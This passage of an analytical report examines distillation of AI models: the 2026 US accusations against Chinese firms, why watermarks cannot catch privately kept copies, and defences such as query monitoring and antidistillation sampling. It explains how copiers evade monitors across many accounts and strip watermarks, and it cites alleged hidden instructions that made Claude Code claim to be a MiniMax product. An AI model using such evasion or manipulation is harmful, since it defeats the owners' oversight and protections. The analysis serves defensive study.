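Not all American companies supported the campaign against distillation. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a joint letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. According to Caixin Global, they called distillation an essential technique and urged the government to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures instead of broad restrictions. Some signatories had an interest in this. Microsoft, for example, sells access to Chinese open-weight models through its cloud service. On 10 August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and said it had used distillation throughout the model's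 training.

China's commerce ministry made its own accusation on 27 July, saying "It is understood that many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry also told Washington to stop its "smearing and sanction threats" and promised to take necessary measures if American actions harmed China's interests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

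The general claim is plausible, and there is at least one public example. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to test whether the Chinese model's censorship would carry over. Semafor described the experiment in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT did this openly and for research. The American complaint concerns false accounts and broken terms, so examples of Americans distilling Chinese models don't rebut it unless they also involved deception or a breach. Such examples do support Beijing's narrower point that distillation is a normal technique, which Anthropic and the US government both accept.

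### The joint advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies already accused. The agencies allege that the six companies took billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting no later than late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

The agencies also go further than Anthropic did in February by saying which American models were used to train which Chinese ones. They allege, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Such a claim requires evidence that the data was used in training, as well as evidence of the queries. The agencies may have this evidence from intelligence sources, but the advisory does not describe a test of any finished model that would support the claim.

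Some details don't fit together. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on that list existed. The list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems are a reason for caution about the claims linking particular models, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

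The agencies describe mostly traffic evidence. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. StepFun allegedly spread its sessions across a pool of employees' accounts. Some of this evidence, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, repeats what Anthropic had already published, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's account.

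The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out data obtained through distillation. The objection is fair if the distillation took place, but SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer no cost estimate of their own.

The agencies say that MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. A student model trained on the resulting answers might learn to give MiniMax's name instead of Claude's, which is another reason a model's name is poor evidence of copying.

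The agencies recommend three immediate actions for American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for instance by comparing what a subscription costs with how much the customer uses it, and by checking new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once.
2. Subtly change the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
3. Share information between model developers, cloud platforms and the services that pass queries on to them.

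None of these involves a watermark. SecureWorld's account of the longer recommendations adds limits on query rates, obscured outputs, access controls and tests by friendly attackers, but no watermarks. The agencies want to stop copiers from collecting useful answers.

Accusations based on traffic can also be wrong. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large businesses can produce some of the same signals as distillers, so heavy use alone does not establish misuse. The error rate is harder to estimate than a watermark's, because nobody has a formula for how often an honest customer's traffic will resemble a distiller's.

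China rejected the advisory the next day. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, accused Washington of using them to suppress competition, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li, writing in the state-run *Global Times*, objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. That goes too far, since the advisory is specific about methods and models, but outsiders can't check most of its claims. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government than about the companies. They say that the government was likely aware of the campaigns, but do not allege that it directed them.

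### Sanctions, bills and lawsuits

The television station KEYT reported that Bessent threatened sanctions again in September, this time over covert distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. The United States does not appear to have imposed any sanctions for such distillation by early December 2026.

In a related case in October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had founded an AI company in Shanghai. According to an Associated Press report, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), a federal jury had convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing. The five companies are Ding's own, a startup incubator that had invested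 in it, and three others linked to the incubator. Beijing objected to these sanctions too. But the case concerned secrets that an employee took from Google, so it does little to settle whether training on a model's answers is theft.

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter distillation campaigns. The bill was still a proposal when CNAS published its report in June.

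Existing export controls may not cover distillation. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to it. CNAS explains that the department does not count cloud computing or a model's answers as controlled items, so an American company might still be allowed to answer a listed company's queries. CNAS therefore recommended that the president declare a national emergency over distillation and use the resulting powers to prohibit such services. It suggested starting with the resellers and imposing full sanctions on Chinese developers only if they continued.

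At least up to September, American developers had also preferred lobbying to suing their Chinese rivals. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin that neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to support a claim. Using false accounts may be easier to prosecute. CNAS suggests that it could amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access under American law. A prosecutor could rely on account and payment records and would not need to show what any Chinese model had learned.

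### Why these models are easy to test

Watermark researchers usually have to assume that a copier will let the owner query the copy. That assumption holds in these cases, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights and American cloud companies sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. An accuser can buy access to a model, or download one and examine it without the developer knowing.

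The test by Sander and colleagues was most sensitive when the owner had both the student's weights and the answers the copier trained on. Anthropic might be able to meet both conditions for these companies if it kept the answers it sent to the suspected accounts. But the answers at issue in February were not watermarked, so such a test cannot settle those allegations.

A watermark test could also show whether a model was trained on Claude's answers, or on other text carrying the same mark, which ordinary comparisons of models leave open. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because skills in science and programming may be easier to extract, but the developers may simply have spent more effort on commercially useful skills. Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require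 training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. A watermark test would not measure how much a model had gained from Claude's answers. CNAS proposes three ways to get better evidence (controlled experiments, monitoring what Chinese developers say, and mapping the resellers), but not watermark tests.

Anthropic could in principle test models trained on Claude's answers since August, but the alleged methods would make this harder. The agencies' list for Moonshot has well over a dozen models from four American companies, and Pan and colleagues found that mixing text from differently marked teachers weakens each mark. Some of the alleged uses might also train the student on little or no text written by Claude. CNAS describes developers using a stronger model to remove bad examples from their training data or to grade a student's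 attempts, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader. However, *Radioactive Feedback* found that grades alone can pass on some trace.

The companies could also look for the mark before training. The agencies say distillers already run quality checks to detect altered answers. A text watermark is harder to notice than a worse answer, but Anthropic has announced this one, and a copier who knows about it can paraphrase the answers or try to cancel the bias.

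A positive result would convince more people if Anthropic did not run the test alone. An independent examiner could download the suspect model and run the test, with decoy keys and independent models as controls. The accused companies would not need to cooperate as long as they kept publishing their models' weights.

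## A copy that is never shown to anyone

Szyller and colleagues designed DAWN to deal only with copiers who open their surrogate to the public through a prediction service. They exclude copiers who keep it "for private use", where neither the owner nor anyone acting for the owner can see its answers. They argue that public rivals do the most damage to the owner's business, and that media watermarking has the same limit, since the owner of a photograph must also get hold of a suspected copy before showing whose it is.

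The argument about damage fits the bird company, which makes its money by selling species names. A rival service could take thousands of its customers, while a birdwatcher who runs a surrogate on a laptop is only one lost customer. The argument fits other models less well, because a firm can profit from using a model without selling it. The comparison with photographs shows that the limit is old, but it can still be harmful, because someone who keeps a stolen model private can use it for work every day rather than just watch it like a stolen film.

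### What other schemes assume

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) studied the extraction of models built on BERT, an early language model from Google. It tested a watermark like DAWN's by falsifying one answer in a thousand. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a surrogate repeated 87 per cent of the false answers after ten passes through the data, compared with 3 per cent for a surrogate trained without them. Accuracy fell by only one point. The paper still calls the method "irrelevant if the attacker instead keeps the model private".

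Later work has mostly assumed that the copy is used publicly. Koda and Morikawa (2024), in *Bounding-box Watermarking*, mark object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture. Their service draws slightly oversized boxes around one kind of object, and surrogates learn to do the same. Their test identified every surrogate in many of their experiments. They assume that the copier opens a service, and cite DAWN's argument about damage to the owner. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (2021) says surrogates should be detectable "if they are deployed publicly". Other papers include public use in their definition of the copier, who runs a cloud service in *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and serves "a population of users" in the attacks by Nasery and colleagues.

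Schemes that test the weights need even more access. *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process* (2023) assumes that the owner or a trusted third party can examine the whole suspect model. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) assigns this examination to a judge or court. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one auditor who has the weights and another who can only send queries, but it does not describe an auditor who can do neither.

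Researchers need a model to test, so these are reasonable conditions for an experiment. But when Koda and Morikawa report that they identified 100 per cent of surrogates, they are counting only the surrogates they could query.

### Why a better mark cannot help

Let E be everything the verifier observes of the suspect's model, whether answers, weights or both. Verification is a rule that takes E and the owner's secret key and returns either "accuse" or "do not accuse". Let P₁(accuse) be the probability of an accusation when the suspect has a copy, and P₀(accuse) the probability when the suspect does not. To protect innocent suspects, the rule's designer must keep P₀(accuse) at or below some small number α.

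If the copier keeps the model private, E is empty. It is also empty if there is no copy. The rule receives the same input in both cases, so it must accuse equally often in both:

P₁(accuse) = P₀(accuse) ≤ α

With α at 5 per cent, a model's owner could accuse one suspect in twenty at random, which would catch one private copier in twenty and also accuse one innocent company in twenty. Under any sensible rule, the owner accuses no one when there is nothing to examine, and so catches no private copiers.

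The argument doesn't depend on the mark, so improving the mark can't change the result. A surrogate might give the planted answer to every trigger picture, even after every known removal attack, but E would still be empty. A stricter test only lowers the limit on the probability of catching a private copier. DAWN's designers wanted the total risk of a false accusation to stay below 2⁻⁶⁴, so for their test that probability is at most 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰.

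The same reasoning covers a verifier who sees a little. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases, copy and no copy, give to any set of observations. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. The observations that lead to an accusation are one such set, so

P₁(accuse) ≤ α + D

For a copy in private use, D is zero. If the verifier sees so little that D is 0.03, no test with a 5 per cent risk of false accusation can catch more than 8 per cent of copiers. A better watermark can raise D only by changing something the verifier sees.

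The owner can still look for copiers in the query records of its own service, since someone who extracts the bird classifier may have sent it tens of thousands of photographs. This monitoring works just as well without a watermark. Suppose two customers send the same 25,600 photographs, and one trains a surrogate on the answers while the other uses them to caption a museum's archive. DAWN records the same false answers for both, so the company cannot tell from its lists which customer has a copy until someone tests a model. A copier who stole the file of weights may not appear in the query records at all.

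### From a surviving mark to a detected copy

Not every copier who avoids selling the model manages to hide it completely. For copies in general, the chance of detection is a product of three probabilities:

P(detected) = P(exposed) × P(tested, if exposed) × P(mark found, if tested)

Suppose that one copy in ten is exposed, that the owner tests half of the exposed copies, and that the test finds the mark in 90 per cent of those. The owner then detects 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 4.5 per cent of all copies. Improving the mark so that the test finds it 99 per cent of the time would raise detection to 4.95 per cent, and a perfect mark would raise it only to 5 per cent. With the original mark, detection would double to 9 per cent if the owner tested every exposed copy or if twice as many copies were exposed.

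These figures are illustrative. Watermarking research measures the last of the three probabilities, often very carefully, but nobody appears to have measured the first two.

The probabilities also affect one another. A copier who plans to show the copy to others has a reason to try to remove the mark first, so the mark may survive less often in exposed copies than in experiments with unsuspecting copiers. A stronger mark may lead some copiers to keep their copies private. If the share of copies exposed fell from 10 to 9 per cent, the stronger mark would detect 0.09 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 4.46 per cent of copies, slightly fewer than the weaker mark did.

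The longer a hidden copy is kept, the more likely it is to come to light. If the chance is 2 per cent each year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The mark doesn't fade while the weights are stored, and DAWN's registered lists don't expire. But few models are worth using for ten years, and a copier who replaces an old copy will probably delete it.

### What a hidden copy is good for

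A software firm might distil someone else's coding model and run the copy on its own servers for its own engineers. Outsiders see the programs that the firm ships, but can't send the copy a secret prompt to test for the watermark. The owner loses the fees that the engineers would have paid. If the firm competes with the owner, the copy also helps it build rival products faster, which could harm the owner's business almost as much as public resale would. A research laboratory could likewise use a copy to plan experiments and analyse data, and publish only its findings.

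A copier can also use a hidden copy to train the model they show. For example, a copier trying to remove DAWN's watermark can extract a surrogate from the original model, extract a second surrogate from the first, and sell only the second. Szyller and colleagues exclude private use from their assumptions, but their removal experiments include this form of private use.

A state agency could run a copy on a network with no outside connection, for example to translate documents or sort satellite pictures. It would have little reason to remove the mark. In a direct copy, every bit that the owner wrote into the weights could remain intact for as long as the agency used it. But the owner couldn't query the system or read its classified output, and a court in the owner's country would be unlikely to get a foreign agency to hand over the copy. Even if a test were almost certain to find the mark,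 there might be almost no chance of the copy being exposed.

Attackers can also practise on a private copy. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes how such copies can help someone infer sensitive training data or prepare a targeted attack. In autonomous driving, an attacker could reconstruct the model that detects objects and use the copy to design altered road signs. The attacker can test thousands of alterations on the copy without the owner seeing any of them. An alteration that fools one model often fools another, so the attacker then tries only the most promising ones on the original.

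A surrogate for this purpose may not need to be good enough to sell, so the attacker may need fewer queries and collect fewer of the false answers that make up the watermark. An attacker who made a tenth of the queries that DAWN's designers assumed for their digit classifier would collect about 11 false answers instead of 109. The designers' argument about business damage also doesn't fit this case, because a car maker's system that misreads an altered sign can cause a crash whether or not the attacker ever sold the surrogate.

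### Published work from a hidden copy

Even if a copy stays hidden, its outputs may be public, and a watermark in the outputs can appear in everything the copy produces. Checking a trigger set requires sending the trigger inputs to the copy, and checking a mark in the weights requires reading them. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) describes an output watermark for image generators. The owner trains the generator so that its pictures carry the mark, and a verifier can then collect pictures from social networks without access to the model.

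For text, the verifier could pool a suspect's published articles and look for a bias inherited from the owner's watermark. This is harder than testing a model through a service, because the copier chooses the subjects, may edit the text, and may mix it with writing by people. The test by Chang and colleagues uses about a million tokens that the suspect model writes in response to the verifier's own prompts, and its detection rate depends heavily on those prompts, even within mathematics. The rate fell from 83 per cent with problems from the same collection as the training text to 38 per cent with another collection, and to 10 per cent with simple word problems.

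*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for signs of a direct copy in published text without planting any mark. The method relies on a language model's tendency to remember examples from late in training better than early ones. The owner searches the suspect's text for phrases that also occur in the training data, and checks whether matches become more common towards the end of training. If the owner shuffled the data at random, an independent writer's phrases should show no such trend.

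The test needs a great deal of text. With output from an unmodified model of 6.9 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.3 for 640,000 tokens, 0.025 for 1.28 million and 0.002 for 6.4 million. After the model had 10 per cent more training, the median for 6.4 million tokens rose to 0.09. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the test can't identify short pieces such as social media posts, though it might help to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from a particular model.

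Their other test needs much less text but more computing. The owner repeats the last part of the training several times with the data in different orders, then checks whether the suspect's text is more probable under the owner's model than under these variants. For a model with seven billion weights, the median p-value with 640 tokens was 0.0014. The results varied widely, partly because there were only two variants to compare, and a quarter of the trials gave a p-value above 0.06. In experiments with very small models, the test lost its power once the copier had fine-tuned the copy on a number of documents equal to 1 per cent of the original training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed both tests to detect models derived from the owner's weights, not surrogates, which are trained separately on the answers of the owner's model.

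### Later models and narrow products

If the copier uses a hidden copy to train another model and releases the second model, anyone can query it, but its watermark may be weak. DAWN's second-generation surrogates repeated at most 18 per cent of the false answers. A text watermark probably weakens too, because the second student learns from text in which the bias is already fainter. Suppose the hidden student picks favored words two percentage points more often than chance, and the released student keeps a fifth of that excess. Reaching a z-score of 4 then takes 25 times as many tokens, about 190,000 instead of 7,500. An owner could still collect that many, but would need more if the copier had diluted the bias further with text from other sources.

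The copier also controls how each student learns. Chang and colleagues trained theirs with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. Their test detected every student trained with large matrices, but only 16 per cent of those trained with the smallest matrices they tried. The smaller matrices may also have taught the students less, in which case the copier would weaken the mark only by accepting a weaker model. Even a clear positive result would not prove that a hidden copy exists, since the released model might have learned directly from the owner's text.

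A product can use a copied model without showing the copy's full output. Suppose someone extracts a copy of a detector marked by Koda and Morikawa's method and uses it in a sign that counts free spaces in a car park. The mark consists of oversized boxes that the detector draws around certain objects, but the sign shows only the number of free spaces. The original detector's owner therefore can't check for the mark by looking at the sign.

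Some products show only part of the model's answer, which makes each query less informative. Suppose a surrogate of the bird classifier runs inside an app that reports only whether a bird belongs to a protected species. The owner sends 20 trigger pictures, and 15 of the app's replies match the planted answers. If the app named one of a hundred species, a model guessing at random would have a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ of matching at least 15. With two possible replies, the probability is about 2 per cent. The owner can make up for this by sending more pictures, but only if the operator allows it. *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* points out that an operator sees every query and may alter or block the ones that look like a test.

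### Insiders, courts and seized machines

An employee of a company that is using a copy may tell the owner about it. The report is valuable evidence, but the owner still needs the model's answers or its weights to test for a watermark. An employee with access to the model could send it a few dozen trigger inputs and save the answers. If the employee brought out the weights file, the owner could run every kind of test, including those for marks in the weights.

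A court would still have to ask where the file came from, because the owner also has a marked model and could dishonestly present it as the leaked copy. The court would also have to check the key. *MeMark* (2026), which marks networks whose units communicate in pulses, found that someone who can inspect a model may be able to choose a key that already fits it, without having planted a mark. Like earlier schemes, it therefore requires a time-stamped commitment before the model's release.

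A court could order the suspect to provide access, and *Membership is Ownership* addresses this situation. Its judge can examine the weights of both models and compare them with public models that serve as innocent controls. The scheme is mainly for direct copies that the copier has altered, with distillation as a borderline case. But the owner has to persuade the court to issue the order before anyone can run the test, so the grounds for the order must come from another source, such as query records, an insider or a break-in.

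The suspect might also hand over the wrong model. DAWN's judge can compare a submitted model with the suspect's public service, but a private copy has no public service to compare it with. An examiner would need company records, witnesses or an inspection of the machines to establish which model the staff used.

Seizing the servers gives the suspect less chance to substitute another model and may yield the training data, which can make a text watermark much easier to detect. Chang and colleagues trained marked student models further on unmarked text. The table shows the percentage that each test then detected, with a one-token window and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The older test is by Sander and colleagues. The further training also improved the students' scores on school mathematics by five to seven points, so a copier would have good reason to do it anyway.

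| Further training on | New test, answers only | Older test, answers only | Older test, weights and original training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 1 | 15 | 82 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 16 | 34 | 97 |

If the suspect had deleted the training text, an owner who had kept the answers it sent to the suspect's accounts could supply it.

For DAWN, the training data might be better evidence than the model. If investigators found a folder of photographs in which 109 labels matched the false answers on one account's list, they could link the folder to that account even if the surrogate no longer reproduced any of those answers. They would still need to show that someone had trained a model on the folder.

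Encryption could prevent both kinds of examination. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting models that run on phones and other devices, notes that a thief may redeploy a stolen model in encrypted form, which makes it impractical to read a mark from the weights. Investigators who seize a switched-off server and can't get the key may be unable to test the copy stored on it.

### Whether a watermark still deters

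The usual reply is that watermarks are meant to discourage copying for profit. Asokan describes the best response to extraction as "Deterrence as defense". Szyller and Asokan make the same case for direct copies.

The chain of probabilities supports this for copiers who want customers, because selling access to a copy is certain to expose it. If the owner tests half of such services and finds the mark in 90 per cent of the copies it tests, the seller has a 45 per cent chance of being caught, ten times the earlier figure for copies in general. If selling the copy would bring in $1 million and being caught would cost $3 million, the expected penalty is $1.35 million, so selling would lose money on average. If using the copy in private were worth $400,000 and carried the earlier 4.5 per cent risk, the expected penalty would be only $135,000, and the copier would go ahead.

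In this example the watermark turns a public rival into a private user. The bird company is better off, because the rival was the greater threat to its income. This is a good reason for DAWN to concentrate on public services. It also shows that some critics go too far, because they overlook the thief who wants to sell the model but decides that the risk is too high. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, states that all protection of the owner's rights becomes meaningless once someone has stolen the model. *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021) calls watermarks and fingerprints "helpless against illegal usage and model theft".

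A mark also makes a private copy less valuable to its holder. The holder may later want to offer the copy to customers, use it in a joint project, or sell the company that owns it to a buyer whose lawyers ask where the company's models came from. The mark makes each of these plans risky.

A watermark deters a copier only if the copier expects the owner to test for it and enforce the result. A copier who trusts a removal attack, or who operates where the owner can't bring a case, has less to fear. Deterrence also does nothing for an owner whose main worry is private use. An attacker who decides not to sell a copy of a car's sign-reading model because of its watermark can still use the copy to design altered signs.

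Nobody appears to have measured how many copiers watermarks have discouraged. This would be difficult, because outsiders can't distinguish someone who decided against copying a model from someone who is using a copy in private. The case of the Chinese companies accused of distillation in 2026 doesn't test deterrence either, since the answers at issue in February carried no watermark.

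## Defences that do not depend on seeing the copy

A model's owner cannot test a copy that the copier keeps private. But the copier first has to take the file or query the service, and a measure that stops or spoils the copying at that stage works the same way however the copier plans to use the model.

### Guarding the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a language model, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to armed break-ins. It describes five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. At the second level, the company keeps every copy of the weights on servers it monitors. At the third, which adds protection against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying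 them difficult.

The fourth level includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers take up very little, so a limit can slow theft of the weights without blocking normal use. Suppose a server can send out at most 100 kilobytes a second. One terabyte of weights would take 116 days to leave, but at about four bytes per token the server could still send customers 25,000 tokens a second. The limit does little against extraction, because someone copying the model that way needs only its answers.

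Most of these measures have little effect on honest customers, though some who want to run the model on their own machines may find that the owner won't give them the file. The measures mainly burden the owner's staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to know-how, such as a better training method, which a thief can pick up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A model that a rival built from stolen know-how would not contain the owner's watermark. Protecting know-how at the upper levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel.

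RAND based its levels on interviews with 32 experts and on past attacks, so they are informed judgements rather than measured success rates. Its list includes extraction and distillation, but the experts were especially unsure how feasible these were. Guarding the file is also pointless once the owner has published the weights.

### Watching accounts and queries

A single query rarely gives a copier away, so newer monitors look at many together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of 1,500 queries with past traffic. A small language model turns each query into a point in space, with similar queries close together, and the test then calculates

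MMD² = S(new, new) + S(past, past) − 2 · S(new, past)

S is the average similarity between pairs of queries, taken within the new batch, within past traffic, or across the two. If the new batch resembles past traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of past traffic with one another, so no examples of attacks are needed.

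The test wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary batches and correctly flagged every batch that came entirely from a copier. It flagged 94 per cent of batches when a tenth of the queries came from a copier, and 59 per cent when a twentieth did.

Ordinary traffic in those experiments was fairly uniform, and real customers are harder to predict. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applies the same test to a public log of real chatbot conversations. The threshold was set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, but the test gave them in 11.6 per cent.

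Khilar then simulated copiers who spread about 1,640 queries a week over 50 accounts, each no busier than a typical customer's. Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost none of them. Khilar's monitor looks for groups of accounts whose queries depart from past traffic in the same direction. On 17 weeks of data reserved for a final test, it caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. When the copier mixed in ordinary prompts, the best version of the monitor caught the campaigns in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks.

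The main obstacle is that honest customers also act in groups, such as a class of students who all ask about the same homework. Khilar shows that if an innocent group behaves exactly like the copier's accounts in a fraction π of weeks, and the operator tolerates false alarms in a fraction α, then no test can catch the copier in more than α/π of weeks. If α is 1 per cent and π is 10 per cent, the limit is one week in ten. In one experiment, honest accounts that ran a standard mathematics test on the model set off the alarm about 80 per cent of the time, as often as copiers did.

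In the main experiments, the copier's accounts also made up at least 14 per cent of those monitored. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable when the share was 2.5 per cent or less, and on a large service it could be far smaller. Payment and network records could help. Khilar's method found almost all of a campaign's remaining accounts when given 30 per cent of them, but the calculation used the campaign's true size, which a real operator wouldn't know.

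A monitor may limit the quality of a copy even when it fails to detect the copier. The campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small student model at most 42 per cent of the improvement it got from an easily detected campaign. If this holds for larger models, a copier has to accept a worse copy to avoid detection, even if the copy is only used in private. But if the monitor detects the copier only after it has collected enough answers to train the copy, the provider can't take those answers back.

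Monitoring burdens honest customers with mistaken bans and extra checks. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because copiers exploited these routes most often. Genuine students and new companies therefore have to prove more before they can use the service.

### Making queries expensive

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes customers do some computing before they can read them. The customer's computer receives a string and has to find characters to add to it so that the hash of the result begins with k zeros in binary. It can only do this by guessing, which takes 2^k tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server checks the solution by computing a single hash.

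The owner sets the difficulty of the puzzle by estimating how much each answer reveals. The bird company would train many separate models on its photographs and have them vote on the customer's picture. The answer reveals little about the training data if nearly all the models vote "wren", and more if they disagree. The service keeps a running total for each customer, compares it with the total expected of an honest customer after the same number of queries, and makes the puzzles harder as the gap widens.

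The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10, where the owner's model was 95.6 per cent accurate.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | – |
| Copier with unrelated pictures | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 86,185 seconds | 87.8% |
| Copier with pictures of the right kind | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

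The puzzles slowed the copier who used unrelated pictures by a factor of 174, but slowed the one who used suitable pictures by only a quarter, about as much as they slowed the honest customer. The copier with suitable pictures also made the better copy, so this defence would do little to stop someone who has plenty of real bird photographs.

Even a delay of 86,185 seconds is only about 24 hours of computing, which would cost the copier about ten dollars at the 43 cents an hour that Lukas and colleagues gave for a rented graphics processor. The owner could set harder puzzles, but Dziedzic and colleagues wanted honest customers to wait no more than twice as long as before. A copier could also use several accounts to keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested pricing each query separately to prevent this, but did not test the idea.

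### Answers that teach less

Language-model companies have tried to make their answers less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how a model chooses its words, so that another model trained on the text gets worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics.

The owner doesn't know what student the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It first calculates how the stand-in's weights would have to change to make it worse at the task, and saves a second version with its weights moved a small step, ε, in that direction. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, the program gives each candidate v the score

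score(v) = log p_teacher(v) / τ + λ · [log p_worse(v) − log p_stand-in(v)] / ε

The first term is the teacher's ordinary preference, and τ controls how random its choices are. The bracket is positive if the worsened stand-in gives the token a higher probability than the original does. Training on such a token should push a student's weights in the harmful direction too. λ sets how much the bracket counts. The program then converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token as usual.

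The stand-in has to run twice for every token. In the experiments, it had three billion weights and the teacher had seven billion, so this would nearly double the computation. The method worked even though the student and the stand-in came from different model families.

Honest customers also get worse answers. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could push the student below its score before distillation while still getting 70 per cent right. Making the teacher's choices more random did this only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) estimates the trade-off at roughly a 40 per cent loss of accuracy for the student for a 20 per cent loss for the teacher. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy. The owner could alter only the answers sent to suspected distillers, as the NSA, CISA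 and FBI recommend, but then the defence works only as well as the monitoring that identifies them.

Companies also withhold information. Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and their owners usually show customers only a summary, which lets them check the general approach but not the details.

### Training after distillation

Researchers had tested these defences by measuring the student immediately after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a capable copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems with checkable solutions and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In their experiments, students that went through both stages generally did better than those that went through only one.

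They tested antidistillation sampling and reasoning summaries but no watermarks, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning removes watermarks. They mention only in passing that earlier work found text watermarks easy to break by rephrasing. Chang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning removes a text watermark and found that it made little difference.

The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on three sets of mathematics questions. The Qwen student had half a billion weights, and the Llama student had three billion.

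| Text used for distillation | Qwen, before reinforcement learning | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered answers | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher 10% less accurate | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher 30% less accurate | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher 86% less accurate | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

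For Qwen, reinforcement learning erased the effect of the defence unless the owner had made the teacher nearly useless. But it also erased most of the benefit of distillation, leaving little for the defence to protect. The student that had never seen the teacher's answers finished within about a point of the others on average. The evidence is clearer on one of the harder sets, where students trained on unaltered or moderately altered answers all solved about 39 per cent, compared with 37 per cent without distillation.

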